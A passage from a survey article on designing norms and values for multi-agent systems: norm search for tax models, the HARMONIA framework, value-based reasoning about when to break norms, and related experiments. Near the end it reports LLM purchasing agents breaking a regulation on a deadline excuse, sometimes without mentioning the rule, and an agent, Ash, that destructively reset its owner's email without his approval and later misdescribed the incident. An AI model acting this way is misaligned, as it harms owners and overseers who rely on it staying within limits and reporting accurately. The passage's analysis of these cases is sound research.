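Montes and Sierra searched for good norms with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the better ones. They estimated each candidate's alignment with the values from 500 simulated runs. In separate searches, they maximized alignment with each value alone, the product of the two alignments (adjusted so that two negative alignments don't give a positive product), and the lower of the two alignments.

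| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes or fines | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Highest minimum | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms chosen for equality tax everyone at fairly similar rates and nearly eliminate differences in wealth, but most evaders end up as the richest members of society. A designer who considered only equality would not see this from the equality score.

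The norms chosen for fairness tax the two richest fifths at about 70% and give the largest share of the fund, 42%, to the middle fifth. Caught evaders are mostly poor and uncaught ones mostly rich, so few evaders are in the middle. The poorest fifth pays and receives almost nothing, which keeps the evaders there poor. Montes and Sierra calculated that redistribution contributed about as much to fairness as catching evaders or fining them. It also left many law-abiding agents poorer. The fairness score does not reflect this harm because it depends only on where the evaders end up.

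The choice of norm also depends on how the designer combines values. Among the three agents with 90 coins, maximising the lower of the two scores gives a tax of about 27%, at which equality and keeping one's earnings both score 0.73. A weighted sum would never make this the single best tax, because each extra percentage point of tax raises the equality score by one fixed amount and lowers the earnings score by another. The best tax is therefore 100% if the weight on equality is above 0.73 and zero if it is below.

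### Searching for several values at once

A designer can also postpone the decision about weights. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, use evolutionary algorithms to look for all the norm sets for which no other set does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The agents then vote on these sets.

Riad and colleagues adapted the tax model and tried four algorithms. With two values, NSGA-II had the best average results and MOMBI2 by far the worst. With five values, MOEA/DD did best overall, and MOMBI2 was among the best on one of the two quality measures. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect which norms the agents get to vote on.

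For equality and fairness, the winning norms scored 0.86 and 0.80, and Riad and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the earlier one. This comparison is doubtful because the norms they report catch 92% of evaders, although their model allows at most 50%, and the shares of the fund add up to 276%. Unless the program rescaled these numbers before using them, it was solving an easier problem.

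In the version with five values, the government wants equality, the richest fifth wants wealth, the second-richest wants a large gain from the fund, the middle fifth wants fairness, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. Under the winning norms, the poorest fifth pays a 71% tax, the highest rate of all. The voting procedure may explain this. Each agent picks one of the adjustable numbers at random and votes for the solution in which that number is highest. A poor agent that picks its own tax rate therefore votes for a high tax, although its group values a low one. Voting can help settle a conflict between values, but only if agents vote according to their values.

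### From "appropriate distribution" to a procedure

Most laws are far less precise than a tax rate, which is a number that a program can use directly. In *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour*, Vázquez-Salceda quotes Spanish regulations that require the National Transplant Organization to provide for "an appropriate distribution of organs" and require living donors to consent. This vagueness is useful because a term the law doesn't define, such as consent, can come to include electronically signed documents without an amendment, but a program needs a precise definition.

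HARMONIA, a framework from Vázquez-Salceda's doctoral thesis, turns abstract regulations into working procedures in steps. *Organizing Multiagent Systems* (Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, 2005) includes it in a larger framework called OMNI. The table applies the steps to organ allocation. The abstract norms are examples from Vázquez-Salceda, and the other entries are invented.

| Level | Organ allocation | What the designer decides | What is lost |
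|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Patients should receive fair treatment | What matters | Nothing yet, but nobody knows what to do |
| Abstract norm | The organisation must distribute organs appropriately and must not discriminate by age | Who is responsible, and for what | Other ways of serving the value |
| Concrete norm | The organisation must offer each organ to the most urgent compatible patient, or to the one who has waited longest if several are equally urgent | What "appropriate" means | Other reasonable meanings, such as saving the most years of life |
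| Rule | It is a violation to offer an organ to one patient while a more urgent compatible patient is waiting | What counts as a violation, who checks, and what happens next | Anything that nobody can check, such as motives |
| Procedure | A program sorts the waiting list, contacts the first patient's hospital, waits 30 minutes, and moves on to the next | Each step and its timing | The ability to deal with cases that the steps do not cover |

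The ban on age discrimination shows why the steps are necessary. A designer can easily write it in deontic logic as F(discriminate(x, y, age)), where F means "forbidden". But as Vázquez-Salceda points out, agents are unlikely to have an action called "discriminate", so the formula does not rule out anything they do. The designer has to decide which actions count as discrimination. Deleting dates of birth from the waiting list may not be enough if the program ranks patients by a health score that falls with age.

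Some norms concern reasons that nobody can observe. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues give the example of a conference where reviewers must judge papers only by their quality. The organisers cannot check this directly, but they can require reviewers to give objective reasons for their judgements. A transplant organisation could similarly require hospitals to give a medical reason for declining an organ.

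Guidance becomes more specific at each level, from norms to rules to procedures. Two hospitals may disagree about what is appropriate, but not about which patient is at the top of a sorted list. Because the purpose of a procedure can get lost along the way, HARMONIA records which norm each rule and procedure comes from. When a law changes, designers can find the code that depends on it. Agents can also trace a procedure back to its purpose. If the first patient's hospital does not respond because its network is down, an agent that knows the norm behind the procedure has a reason to try the telephone before moving on to the next patient. OMNI gives agents both the rules and the procedures, so simpler agents can follow the procedures alone.

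The connection between values and abstract norms is the weakest. In OMNI, an organisation defines a value by listing the norms that contribute to it. If fair treatment means following the listed norms, those norms are fair by definition, even if hospitals start to exaggerate how urgent their patients are. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues also say that a norm contributes to a value only if following it always leads to states that fulfil the value better. This would require a standard independent of the norms, which they do not provide. Montes and Sierra have one, since they grade outcomes separately from the norms, but they need a numerical score for each value, and a score for the appropriate distribution of organs is hard to find.

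### Norms as limits and values as goals

In HARMONIA, values do most of their work while designers are writing the norms. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose an architecture in which values also guide agents when they act. It treats norms as constraints, which an action either satisfies or violates, and values as objectives, which an action can serve to different degrees. Norms define an acceptable region, and the agent chooses the best action within it:

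a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

Here, s is the situation, a is an action, v(s, a) is how well the action serves the agent's values, and AR is the acceptable region. For example, under a speed limit of one metre per second, a robot that values saving energy would choose the most efficient speed up to that limit. The size of the region depends on a default the designer has to set. Either an action is acceptable unless a norm forbids it, or it is acceptable only if a norm explicitly permits or requires it.

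Values have two other uses in this architecture. When norms conflict and leave no acceptable action, as with the robot between the aisle and the fire door, values help determine which norm to set aside. Agents also use values to endorse or reject norms. Each agent has a minimum for each value. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action meets all the agent's minimums, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. Suppose the richest of the three taxpayers has minimums of 0.6 for equality and 0.85 for keeping one's earnings. The 10% tax is strongly acceptable to it, but the 20% tax is only weakly acceptable. Sileno and Zurek distinguish between following a norm and endorsing it, so the taxpayer may pay the higher tax anyway.

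The architecture also offers a reason why groups rely on norms even when they care about outcomes. Others can often see immediately whether an agent has followed a norm, whereas the consequences of an action may be delayed, uncertain or hard to attribute. Newcomers can therefore start by following the norms and learn later which values the norms serve. They need to know the values when it is unclear whether the norms are still appropriate.

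Sileno and Zurek present this as a conceptual sketch and report no experiments. They do not specify how an agent should combine its values or exactly how it should resolve conflicts between norms, and these are the hardest parts to build. The formula describes only one agent's choice, so norms are still needed to keep two robots from both entering the aisle.

### What the choice of norms depends on

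A simulation can only predict the effects of norms on the agents it contains. In Montes and Sierra's model, evaders try to avoid tax however high the fine is, and all other agents always pay, so fines make evaders poorer but never deter anyone. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to be different for agents that reason about whether to comply.

The three taxpayers show how much such reactions matter. Suppose the 20% tax discourages the richest agent, so that it earns 50 coins instead of 60. After the tax, the agents have about 13.3, 21.3 and 45.3 coins. Equality rises from 0.704 to 0.733, but all three agents have fewer coins than if the richest had kept earning 60.

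The length of the simulation can also change the result. If the agents apply the 10% tax twice, without earning anything in between, the Gini index falls to 0.30. The lower tax then meets the target of 0.70.

The scale on which a designer measures a value can change which norm is chosen. Montes and Sierra measure equality as 1 − 2 × the Gini index, which makes every difference in equality twice as large as it would be under 1 − the Gini index. If the three agents switched to this formula and still scored keeping one's earnings at 0.9 and 0.8, the 20% tax would win once the weight on equality reached 0.57, instead of 0.73. The agents would care about equality no more than before, so a weight has little meaning unless people also know the scale behind it.

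Whoever sets the weights can have a lot of power over the result, and often a stake in it. The richest agent ends up with 54 coins if equality has a weight of 0.75, and 57 if the weight is 0.70. Montes and Sierra leave the meaning of values entirely to the system's designer, which is reasonable if one company owns all the agents. Montes and colleagues propose instead that agents negotiate the norms themselves, each judging the candidates by the values its human designer gave it. This would suit an open system better, but the richest agent's owner would have a reason to understate how much the agent values equality.

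The choice of norms also needs regular review. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out that a match between norms and values does not last, because members come and go and their values change. If the richest of the three agents leaves, the other two hold 10 and 20 coins, and equality is 0.83 without any tax. In an open system, there may be nobody to notice this and repeal the tax. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) looked for institutions that could do this in OpenClaw, an ecosystem of independently deployed AI agents that interact over the internet. Ruan found technical infrastructure but "almost no active governance".

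## How agents use values to decide when to break a norm

When an agent meets a case that a norm does not fit, it has only a few seconds to act, and even a well-governed system cannot revise the norm that quickly. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, therefore argue that agents in open systems should know what their norms are for, so that they can tell when breaking a norm would serve its purpose better than following it.

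One example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A town puts up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park and protect the people inside. The designers can prove in a formal model that no vehicle will get in. Then someone in the middle of the park has a heart attack, which the model did not include, and the bollards keep the ambulance out, so the norm endangers the people it exists to protect.

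Bollards are a form of regimentation. If the town replaced them with a fine, the ambulance driver would still have a reason to stay outside. The town could exempt ambulances, but then it would also have to think of fire engines or a passing doctor's car, and someone could always come up with another exception. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare this to the rule that birds can fly, which has exceptions for penguins, injured birds and birds with their feet in concrete.

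One account, following the philosopher R. M. Hare, treats norms as the stored conclusions of earlier moral thinking. Agents can usually rely on them instead of working everything out from scratch. Dignum and Dignum add that a norm's importance becomes apparent when people decide to violate it. People accept, for example, that someone driving a partner in labour to the maternity ward will break the speed limit. Dignum and Dignum think such violations reveal the values a society shares.

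### Arguments that depend on a value ordering

To let a program reason in this way, Bench-Capon and Modgil use a transition system, a map of the possible states of the world and the joint actions that lead from one to another. If the agents perform the joint action j in state q, the next state is τ(q, j). Each transition from q to a state q′ has a label δ(q, q′, v) for every value v. The label is "+" if the transition promotes the value, "−" if it demotes it and "=" if it does neither. The labels belong to joint actions because one agent's choice often does not determine the outcome. For example, entering an aisle is safe only if the other robot waits.

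An agent uses the system in three stages:

1. It builds the map, using what it knows about causes and effects and about its values.
2. It decides what to believe about the current state and about what the other agents will do.
3. It turns the labels into arguments for and against its possible actions, and works out which arguments survive.

A typical argument for an action is "enter the aisle, because this promotes progress", and a typical argument against it is "do not enter, because this risks a collision and so demotes safety". The second argument attacks the first and defeats it unless the agent ranks progress above safety. In general, an attack succeeds only if the attacking argument's value ranks at least as high as the value of the argument it attacks. Agents that rank values differently can therefore accept different arguments, and each can state its reasons. For any given ordering,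 the method yields exactly one set of accepted arguments, as long as no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

### A blocked lane and an oncoming car

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply this to the British law that drivers must keep to the left. A stationary obstacle blocks a driver's lane while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Both cars can still stop safely. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions. The values are the progress and safety of each driver and the safety of pedestrians.

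| The driver's action | The oncoming car's action | Joint actions | Norm | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Any | 10 | Obeyed | The driver hits the obstacle and loses progress and safety |
| Stop | Any | 5 | Obeyed | The driver loses progress |
| Change lane | Continue or slow down | 2 | Broken | A head-on collision, in which both lose progress and safety |
| Change lane | Stop | 1 | Broken | The other driver loses progress |
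| Change lane | Change lane | 1 | Broken | The other driver loses progress and safety |
| Change lane | Mount the pavement | 1 | Broken | Possible harm to pedestrians |
| Mount the pavement | Any | 5 | Broken | Possible harm to pedestrians |

Pedestrians are also at risk in the first two rows if the oncoming car mounts the pavement. The law is meant to promote progress and safety, but every way of obeying it here reduces the driver's progress, and continuing or slowing down also reduces safety. This gives the driver a reason to consider breaking the law.

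Suppose first that the driver ranks everyone's safety above progress. Changing lane would promote progress, but the risk of a head-on collision defeats that argument. The risk to pedestrians likewise defeats the argument for mounting the pavement. Continuing and slowing down both end in a crash, so the driver stops and obeys the law.

A driver who ranks progress above safety does not accept these objections. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's example, this driver changes lane and hopes that the other car stops. If it does, nobody gets hurt and only the other driver loses time. If the driver doubts that the other car will stop, mounting the pavement becomes an option, but it could cause an even worse accident. The choice between the two violations therefore depends on how the driver ranks the values and on what the driver expects the other to do.

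If no other car is coming, changing lane has no downside, while stopping still delays the car and mounting the pavement might still hurt someone. Both drivers then change lane. The cautious driver breaks the same law it obeyed a moment earlier, and does so in the safest way available. In practice, it can stop, let the other car pass and then go around the obstacle.

The reckless driver's plan relies on the other driver being less reckless. Bench-Capon and Modgil call this assumption normally acceptable, but it is a poor one for self-driving cars that run the same program. If the other car also puts progress first and expects everyone else to give way, it continues in its lane and the two cars collide.

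The labels also don't record how much an action promotes or demotes a value, so a wait of ten seconds counts the same as a wait of an hour. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave this to later work. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), an agent gives each plan a numerical utility based on its actions and on the norms it follows or violates, so it can break a norm to achieve an important goal or to comply with a more important norm. This accounts for degrees, but somebody has to supply the numbers, and the agent can't learn what a norm such as "no vehicles in the park" is for from the number assigned to it.

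### The stalled robot

The same method applies to the two robots at the aisle. Suppose the northbound robot stalls just outside the southern end, leaving enough room to get past. Without the 30-second exception, the norm still forbids the southbound robot to enter. The stalled robot cannot move, so only two joint actions remain: the southbound robot enters or it waits. Entering promotes progress, waiting demotes it, and neither affects safety. There is no argument from safety against entering, so the robot may break the norm whichever value it ranks higher.

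This conclusion depends on the robot's belief that the other one will stay where it is. If there is any chance that it restarts and drives in, a robot that ranks safety strictly above progress keeps waiting. A message from the stalled robot that it has switched off its motor would solve this. Without one, the southbound robot can compare expected losses, an option that Bench-Capon and Modgil mention for the road example. If a collision is as bad as 1,000 lost steps and a repair would take 200 steps, entering is better if the chance of a collision is below 20%. If a collision is as bad as 100,000 lost steps, the limit falls to 0.2%.

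### What other agents lose

The southbound robot may also be wrong about the breakdown. If the northbound robot has only paused, it may rely on the norm, drive in without checking and meet the southbound robot in the middle. A norm coordinates robots because each can count on the others to follow it. When some robots make exceptions, even those that never break a norm can count on it less.

Agents may also judge the same exception differently. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's adaptation of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant promises the grasshopper food in return for singing all summer, but the harvest fails and there is not enough for both. The ant can keep its promise and starve, or break it and let the grasshopper starve. Bench-Capon and Modgil consider either choice justifiable. The ant's choice depends on its values, so the grasshopper cannot tell from the promise alone whether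 it will eat.

A robot that makes exceptions to norms is generally harder to predict than one that always obeys. Others can predict an obedient robot from the norm and the situation alone, but if it makes exceptions, they also need to know how it ranks its values and what it believes about the situation.

Finally, an agent can use its values as an excuse to break a norm. Almost any violation promotes some value, and a robot in a hurry has a reason to decide that the other robot has broken down.

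### Deadlines as an excuse

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how easily language models find such excuses. Twelve models played Penny, a company's purchasing assistant told to watch costs and delivery times. An employee asked Penny to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation that, for purchases over $1,000, favoured suppliers with ISO 14001 certification. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two.

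The researchers phrased the regulation as a command, as a neutral statement that it existed, or as explicitly optional. They paired each version with no fine or a small, medium or large one, and ran each combination 25 times. Averaged over all combinations, the share of choices that went to certified suppliers ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. These averages overstate rule-breaking, because in a third of the combinations the prompt allowed any supplier.

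The individual conditions are more informative. The table shows the percentage of certified choices for six of the models. In the last two columns, the employee also pleaded an urgent deadline, and in the last column, the prompt told Penny to follow all laws "regardless of user request".

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral, no fine | Neutral, small fine, deadline | Same, with order to follow the law |
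|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 9 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 0 | 8 |

A small fine could make an agent less likely to follow a rule. With a plain command and no fine, Gemini always chose a certified supplier, but it did so only 34% of the time when the prompt added that a $2,400 fine was possible but unlikely. Okamoto and colleagues put the expected fine at $480, far below the $2,400 that the company saved by breaking the rule. They compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. However, their own experiment cannot fully isolate this effect, because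 the prompt with the fine also said that inspectors were unlikely to catch the company, which may have suggested that nobody took the rule seriously.

The deadline was the most effective excuse. Without the order to follow the law, it brought the rate of choosing a certified supplier down to 9% or less for all twelve models. Some had little room to fall, since Grok was already at 8% with neither the order nor a deadline, but GPT-OSS and Qwen had been at 84% or more. With the order in place, only Qwen recovered fully. GPT-OSS still chose a certified supplier 67% of the time when, instead of citing a deadline, an employee said that they knew the regulation and were overruling it. Open defiance may look more like attempted misuse than an ordinary problem at work does. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, but the drops for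 GPT-OSS and Qwen are far larger than that.

In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule, and most often the model acknowledged the rule and then overrode it. A supervisor can review this reasoning. However, two of the four most compliant models, Mistral Small and Qwen, had the highest shares of violations in which the reasoning did not mention the rule, at 7.4% and 6.6%. A company that picks a model because it rarely breaks rules may find the model's remaining violations harder to spot.

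Most of the twelve models were ones that companies can run themselves, and stronger models may behave differently. Still, the experiment illustrates the objection about excuses, because these agents treated a legal requirement as one consideration among several and let an ordinary deadline outweigh it.

### Limits on what counts as a good reason

One reply, from Bench-Capon and Modgil, is that designers should give agents a value ordering that is acceptable to the society in which they act. More than one ordering may be acceptable. In the fable, the ant may keep or break its promise after a failed harvest, but it may not refuse to pay when it has a surplus. Designers could infer acceptable orderings from court decisions, which often show the value a judge put first, or from stories with a clear moral. Bench-Capon and Modgil do not propose learning the orderings from large datasets, because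 such methods find common rules and the interesting cases are exceptions.

Dignum and Dignum have a similar worry about language models, because justified norm violations are rare and vary widely. It seems less serious for models trained on court decisions and fables than for programs that learn only from records of behaviour. But the purchasing experiment suggests that what models learn from these texts is still not enough, because most people would not expect a rush order for toner to suspend a regulation.

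Even a strict limit on value orderings would not make agents fully predictable. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that some diversity of values may be welcome because it lets agents take on different social roles. Two robots that have to share an aisle, though, would be safer using the same ordering.

Another approach is to have agents justify their violations to others. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022) gives the example of a program that decides whether Alice's phone should ring. It follows three norms: ring for urgent calls, ring for family, and stay silent in meetings. If a relative calls urgently during a meeting, the program rings the phone if the first two norms together outweigh the third. Without an explanation, the agent of another person, Bob, would assume that only the meeting norm applied and would sanction Alice. Her program can therefore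 explain the exception, which Bob's agent may accept. If Bob's agent rejects the explanation, it sanctions Alice, and her program adjusts the weights of its norms.

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) presents Exanna, a framework in which agents choose and judge explanations by the values involved. In simulations, agents that considered the importance of values when explaining themselves resolved conflicts better. Explanations that fitted the values also led to a better social experience than sharing all the information or all the rules, even though they revealed less.

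Having to explain a violation discourages bad excuses only if others can check the facts, and Bob's agent may not know whether the call was urgent. The explanation also usually comes after the violation. That is acceptable when the violation is a ringing phone, but not when it could cause a head-on collision.

A good exception can also become part of the norm. Hare recommends condensing the answer to a hard case into a form people can reuse, and Bench-Capon and Modgil give the example of US courts, which worked out an exception for cars to the constitution's limits on police searches. The 30-second exception to the aisle norm could arise the same way. Agents would then need their own judgment only for the first breakdown, and after that the other robots would be able to predict what an agent would do.

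### A threshold for breaking rules

A designer can also make agents pass a test before they break any norm. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built this into simulated pedestrians that run on language models. The name stands for the four steps of a decision:

1. **Perception:** the agent lists the dangers around it, with their distance and severity, and notes what others are doing and whether a traffic officer is nearby.
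2. **Assessment:** the language model gives five scores from 1 to 100. Four of them cover the risk of getting caught, how many others obey the rule, how strongly others think one should obey it, and the benefit of breaking it. The fifth is legitimacy.
3. **Verdict:** if legitimacy is below the agent's threshold, the agent must comply, whatever the other scores are. Otherwise it weighs them and decides.
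4. **Emulation:** the agent acts, and nearby agents see what it did. If it breaks a rule, it should break only the one that the situation justifies breaking.

The legitimacy score depends on whether obeying the norm would cause real harm, whether the violation is the smallest one that would help, and whether there is no lawful way to achieve the same result.

In one run, a fire broke out in a café. Carlos, a careful scientist, would break traffic rules only if the model scored the legitimacy of doing so above his threshold of 65. When he was two tiles from the fire, the score was 91, and he crossed on red and went the wrong way along a one-way street. At twelve tiles the score was 68, so he kept breaking the rules. At fifteen it was 42, and he went back to obeying them.

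Yehia and colleagues had a language model set each agent's threshold from a description of its character. The thresholds ranged from 40 for a fashion designer who trusts her own judgment to 75 for a retired teacher. With Carlos's scores, the teacher would have had to start obeying the rules by the twelfth tile, while the designer could still have broken them at the fifteenth. Different thresholds make sense in a simulation of people, whose characters differ, but robots meant to coordinate would do better if they all had the same threshold.

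The researchers also ran the simulation without the threshold, and with ordinary simulated agents that had none of PAVE's four steps. The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over five runs.

| | PAVE | PAVE without threshold | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke traffic rules to escape the fire | 81% | 86% | 12% |
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed a traffic officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
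| Jaywalked when late, after seeing others do it | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The comparison with ordinary agents is not very informative about norms. Those agents judged an event's importance mainly by how socially unusual it was, so a fire scored about as low as a red light, and some agents queued at the crossing during the café fire. The middle column, which shows agents without the threshold, is a better comparison. Removing the threshold hardly changed how often agents broke the rules to escape, but agents who were late jaywalked almost ten times as often as they did with it.

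However, the researchers had largely told the agents the right answers. In the prompt for the legitimacy score, they gave a fire two tiles away as an example of a high score and being in a hurry as an example of a low one, and they stated that time pressure does not make a violation necessary. In the prompt for choosing actions, they told agents fleeing a fire not to take a parked bicycle, which is one of the unrelated violations they looked for. The experiment is good evidence that a threshold can hold agents to exceptions a designer has described, but weak evidence that they would recognise an exception nobody foresaw, which is the problem Bench-Capon and Modgil set out to solve.

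The officers add another safeguard. Emma, the fashion designer, stopped for an officer even though the legitimacy of crossing was 78, above her threshold of 40, and continued when the officer let her pass. But agents broke rules in 5% of decisions within three tiles of an officer and in 65% beyond twelve tiles, so part of this obedience may come from the risk of getting caught. Yehia and colleagues did not test officers who contradict each other or cases where it is debatable whether there is an emergency.

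PAVE's test would reject the deadline excuse that worked on the purchasing assistants. Waiting a week for toner injures nobody, so a deadline fails the first question. But the language model scores legitimacy itself, and a model that accepts deadlines as an excuse may also score them too highly. The sentence about time pressure in PAVE's prompt may matter more than the threshold, and designers can write such sentences only for excuses they expect.

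### The agent that wiped its own email

Agents can also misjudge an exception when they are trying to protect someone. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5 and managed an email account for its owner, Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a made-up password and asked the agent to keep it secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that the secret existed, so Natalie asked Ash to delete the email.

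Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash offered what it called a "nuclear" option, to reset the whole email account on its own machine. It asked her to confirm, and she did. Ash then wiped its email setup, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still on the provider's server, where Chris could read it. Chris had to reinstall the email software by hand.

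The reset fails all three of PAVE's questions. Shapira and colleagues point out that Natalie could have changed the password, so keeping the email would have done little harm and a much smaller remedy was available. A better value ordering might not have prevented the mistake because, in Bench-Capon and Modgil's terms, Ash's map of actions and consequences was wrong. It included a transition in which the reset destroyed the secret, and it seems to have left out the loss to Chris.

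Shapira and colleagues see a possible conflict between obeying the owner and keeping a secret for someone else, though they say the case does not establish one. They also cite a parallel in research finding that people cause harm more easily when they are convinced they have a moral reason. The next day, Ash published a post that included the line "Nuclear options work" and inaccurately presented the incident as proof that it could refuse harmful requests, even from people in authority. Another agent, outside the laboratory, took the opposite view and put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password, which was also inaccurate.

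This is a single case from a study in which twenty researchers were trying to make agents fail, so it does not indicate how often such failures happen. It does suggest a safeguard: a norm that an agent must get its owner's approval before destroying anything it cannot restore. Ash asked for confirmation before the reset, but it asked Natalie, who had nothing to lose. The norm would have required Ash to ask its owner, Chris, whatever it thought about secrecy.

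## Experiments that compare norms or specific rules with values

A norm of asking the owner first would probably have saved Ash's email account, but so might more concern for the owner's interests. To find out which works better, researchers have to put comparable agents in the same situation and give some of them norms or specific rules and others values. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) did this with simple simulated agents in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, and Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) did it with language models in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*.

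### Dividing a sum of money

Mercuur and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which two players divide a sum of money. The proposer demands a share. If the responder accepts, the responder gets the rest. If the responder rejects the demand, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about the money in the game should accept any positive offer, but people have rejected offers as high as 40% of the total.

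The researchers compared simulated players with 5,950 demands and replies from earlier experiments with people. A typical experiment had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who met a different anonymous partner in each round. With the total set at 1,000, there were four kinds of simulated group:

- Payoff learners start with equal scores for demanding 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. After each round they add the money they earned to the score of the option they used, and they choose options with probabilities proportional to the scores. Responders do the same with the highest demand they will accept.
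- Value agents weigh wealth against fairness.
- Norm agents do what they think the other side expects.
- Mixed groups contain some value agents and some norm agents. No single agent uses both.

A value agent that would receive r out of 1,000 gives this outcome the utility

u(r) = −(1 + 0.5δ) / (r/1000 + c) − (1 − 0.5δ) / (f(r) + c)

δ is how much more the agent cares about wealth than about fairness, and c is a constant. Fairness, f(r), is 1 for an even split and falls to 0 when one side gets everything. The proposer demands the amount with the highest utility. With c = 0.5, the value used in a later study, a proposer that cares equally about both values demands 525, and one with δ = 0.5 demands 631. The responder compares accepting the offer with rejecting it. Rejection counts as no wealth but perfect fairness, since both sides get nothing. A responder that cares equally about both values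 accepts offers of 174 or more.

Norm-driven agents have no such preferences. A norm-driven proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted. If responders have rejected 700 and accepted 500, it demands 600. A norm-driven responder averages all the demands it has received and rejects any demand above that average.

People presumably bring everyday habits to their first round. Mercuur and colleagues therefore let the simulated players practise until their behaviour settled and then compared it with what people did in the first round.

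| | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |
| Payoff learners | 551 | 259 | 60% |

The value agents behave almost like people, but the researchers had fitted them to the human data. They chose, from three utility formulas, the one that could best produce a human-like distribution of demands. They then tried about 80,000 combinations of the average and spread of δ and kept the one that best matched the human data. With c = 0.5, that combination implies that almost two-thirds of the value agents demand exactly half, while the rest demand about 670 on average. The agents' averages agree with the human ones, but Mercuur and colleagues describe human demands as normally distributed, and the agents' demands are not.

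The payoff learners also had a fitted parameter, but they still made demands similar in size to those of humans only when responders rejected many of them. The researchers varied the norm agents' starting behaviour. Some starting points led to human-like demands, but the acceptance rate always settled at about 50% or 100%. The 50% rate results from the responders' rule, because about half of all demands are above average.

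### What changes over ten rounds

When people play repeatedly, their demands rise slightly, while acceptance first falls a little and then recovers. The value agents cannot reproduce this because nothing in their design changes with experience. Norm agents that started from the human first-round data made demands within the 95% confidence interval for people in nearly every round, but their acceptance rate dropped to about half after the first round.

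Groups that mixed norm agents and value agents matched human behaviour best overall. With 10 norm agents among the 32 players, most of the simulated averages fell within the human intervals. No mixture matched people completely, because demands fit best when a large majority of the players were norm agents, while acceptance fit best when a majority were value agents.

Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values are a static component that keeps behaviour stable, while norms are a dynamic component that lets it change over time. This is a fair description of their agents, but the difference comes from how they designed them. Values would have been dynamic if the value agents had adjusted their weights after each rejection, and norms would have been static if the norm agents had followed a fixed rule such as "never demand more than 600". Most norms that designers write for robots are fixed.

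The study also examined which agents resemble people, and these may not be the agents that coordinate best. Coordination fails in this game when a responder rejects a demand, because the 1,000 is then lost. The value agents lost 18% of the money this way, and the norm agents lost 50%. Some norm agents with extreme starting demands ended up accepting every demand and lost nothing, but they counted as a poor match for people, who do reject demands.

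Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, later gave each agent both values and a norm. An agent's demand is w times the demand based on its values plus (1 − w) times the demand based on the norm. These agents started close to people, demanding 558 compared with 562, but by the tenth round they demanded 647 and people only 584. A likely reason is that the norm for proposers that have never been rejected is the midpoint between their highest demand so far and the full 1,000, so after a successful demand of 560 the norm becomes 780.

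When an agent combines norms and values, it is also hard to tell from its behaviour which it is following. An agent that demands 600 may be acting only on values that favour 600, or it may be giving equal weight to values that favour 500 and a norm of 700. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had to play extra rounds with their agents to narrow down the possibilities. An experimenter comparing norms with values is therefore better off assigning them than inferring them from behaviour.

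### Six language models and an Overseer

Kumar and colleagues assigned them through the prompt. They put six GPT-OSS-120B agents on a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. Three agents had to collect 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other three had to collect 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. An agent could see only the cells next to it. Each turn, it could take one action, such as moving, gathering or depositing resources, sending a message, giving something away, stealing or attacking.

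Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer eliminated the agent that had deposited the least. Agents therefore had reasons both to help their team and to hold back their teammates.

The researchers graded each run with a stability score:

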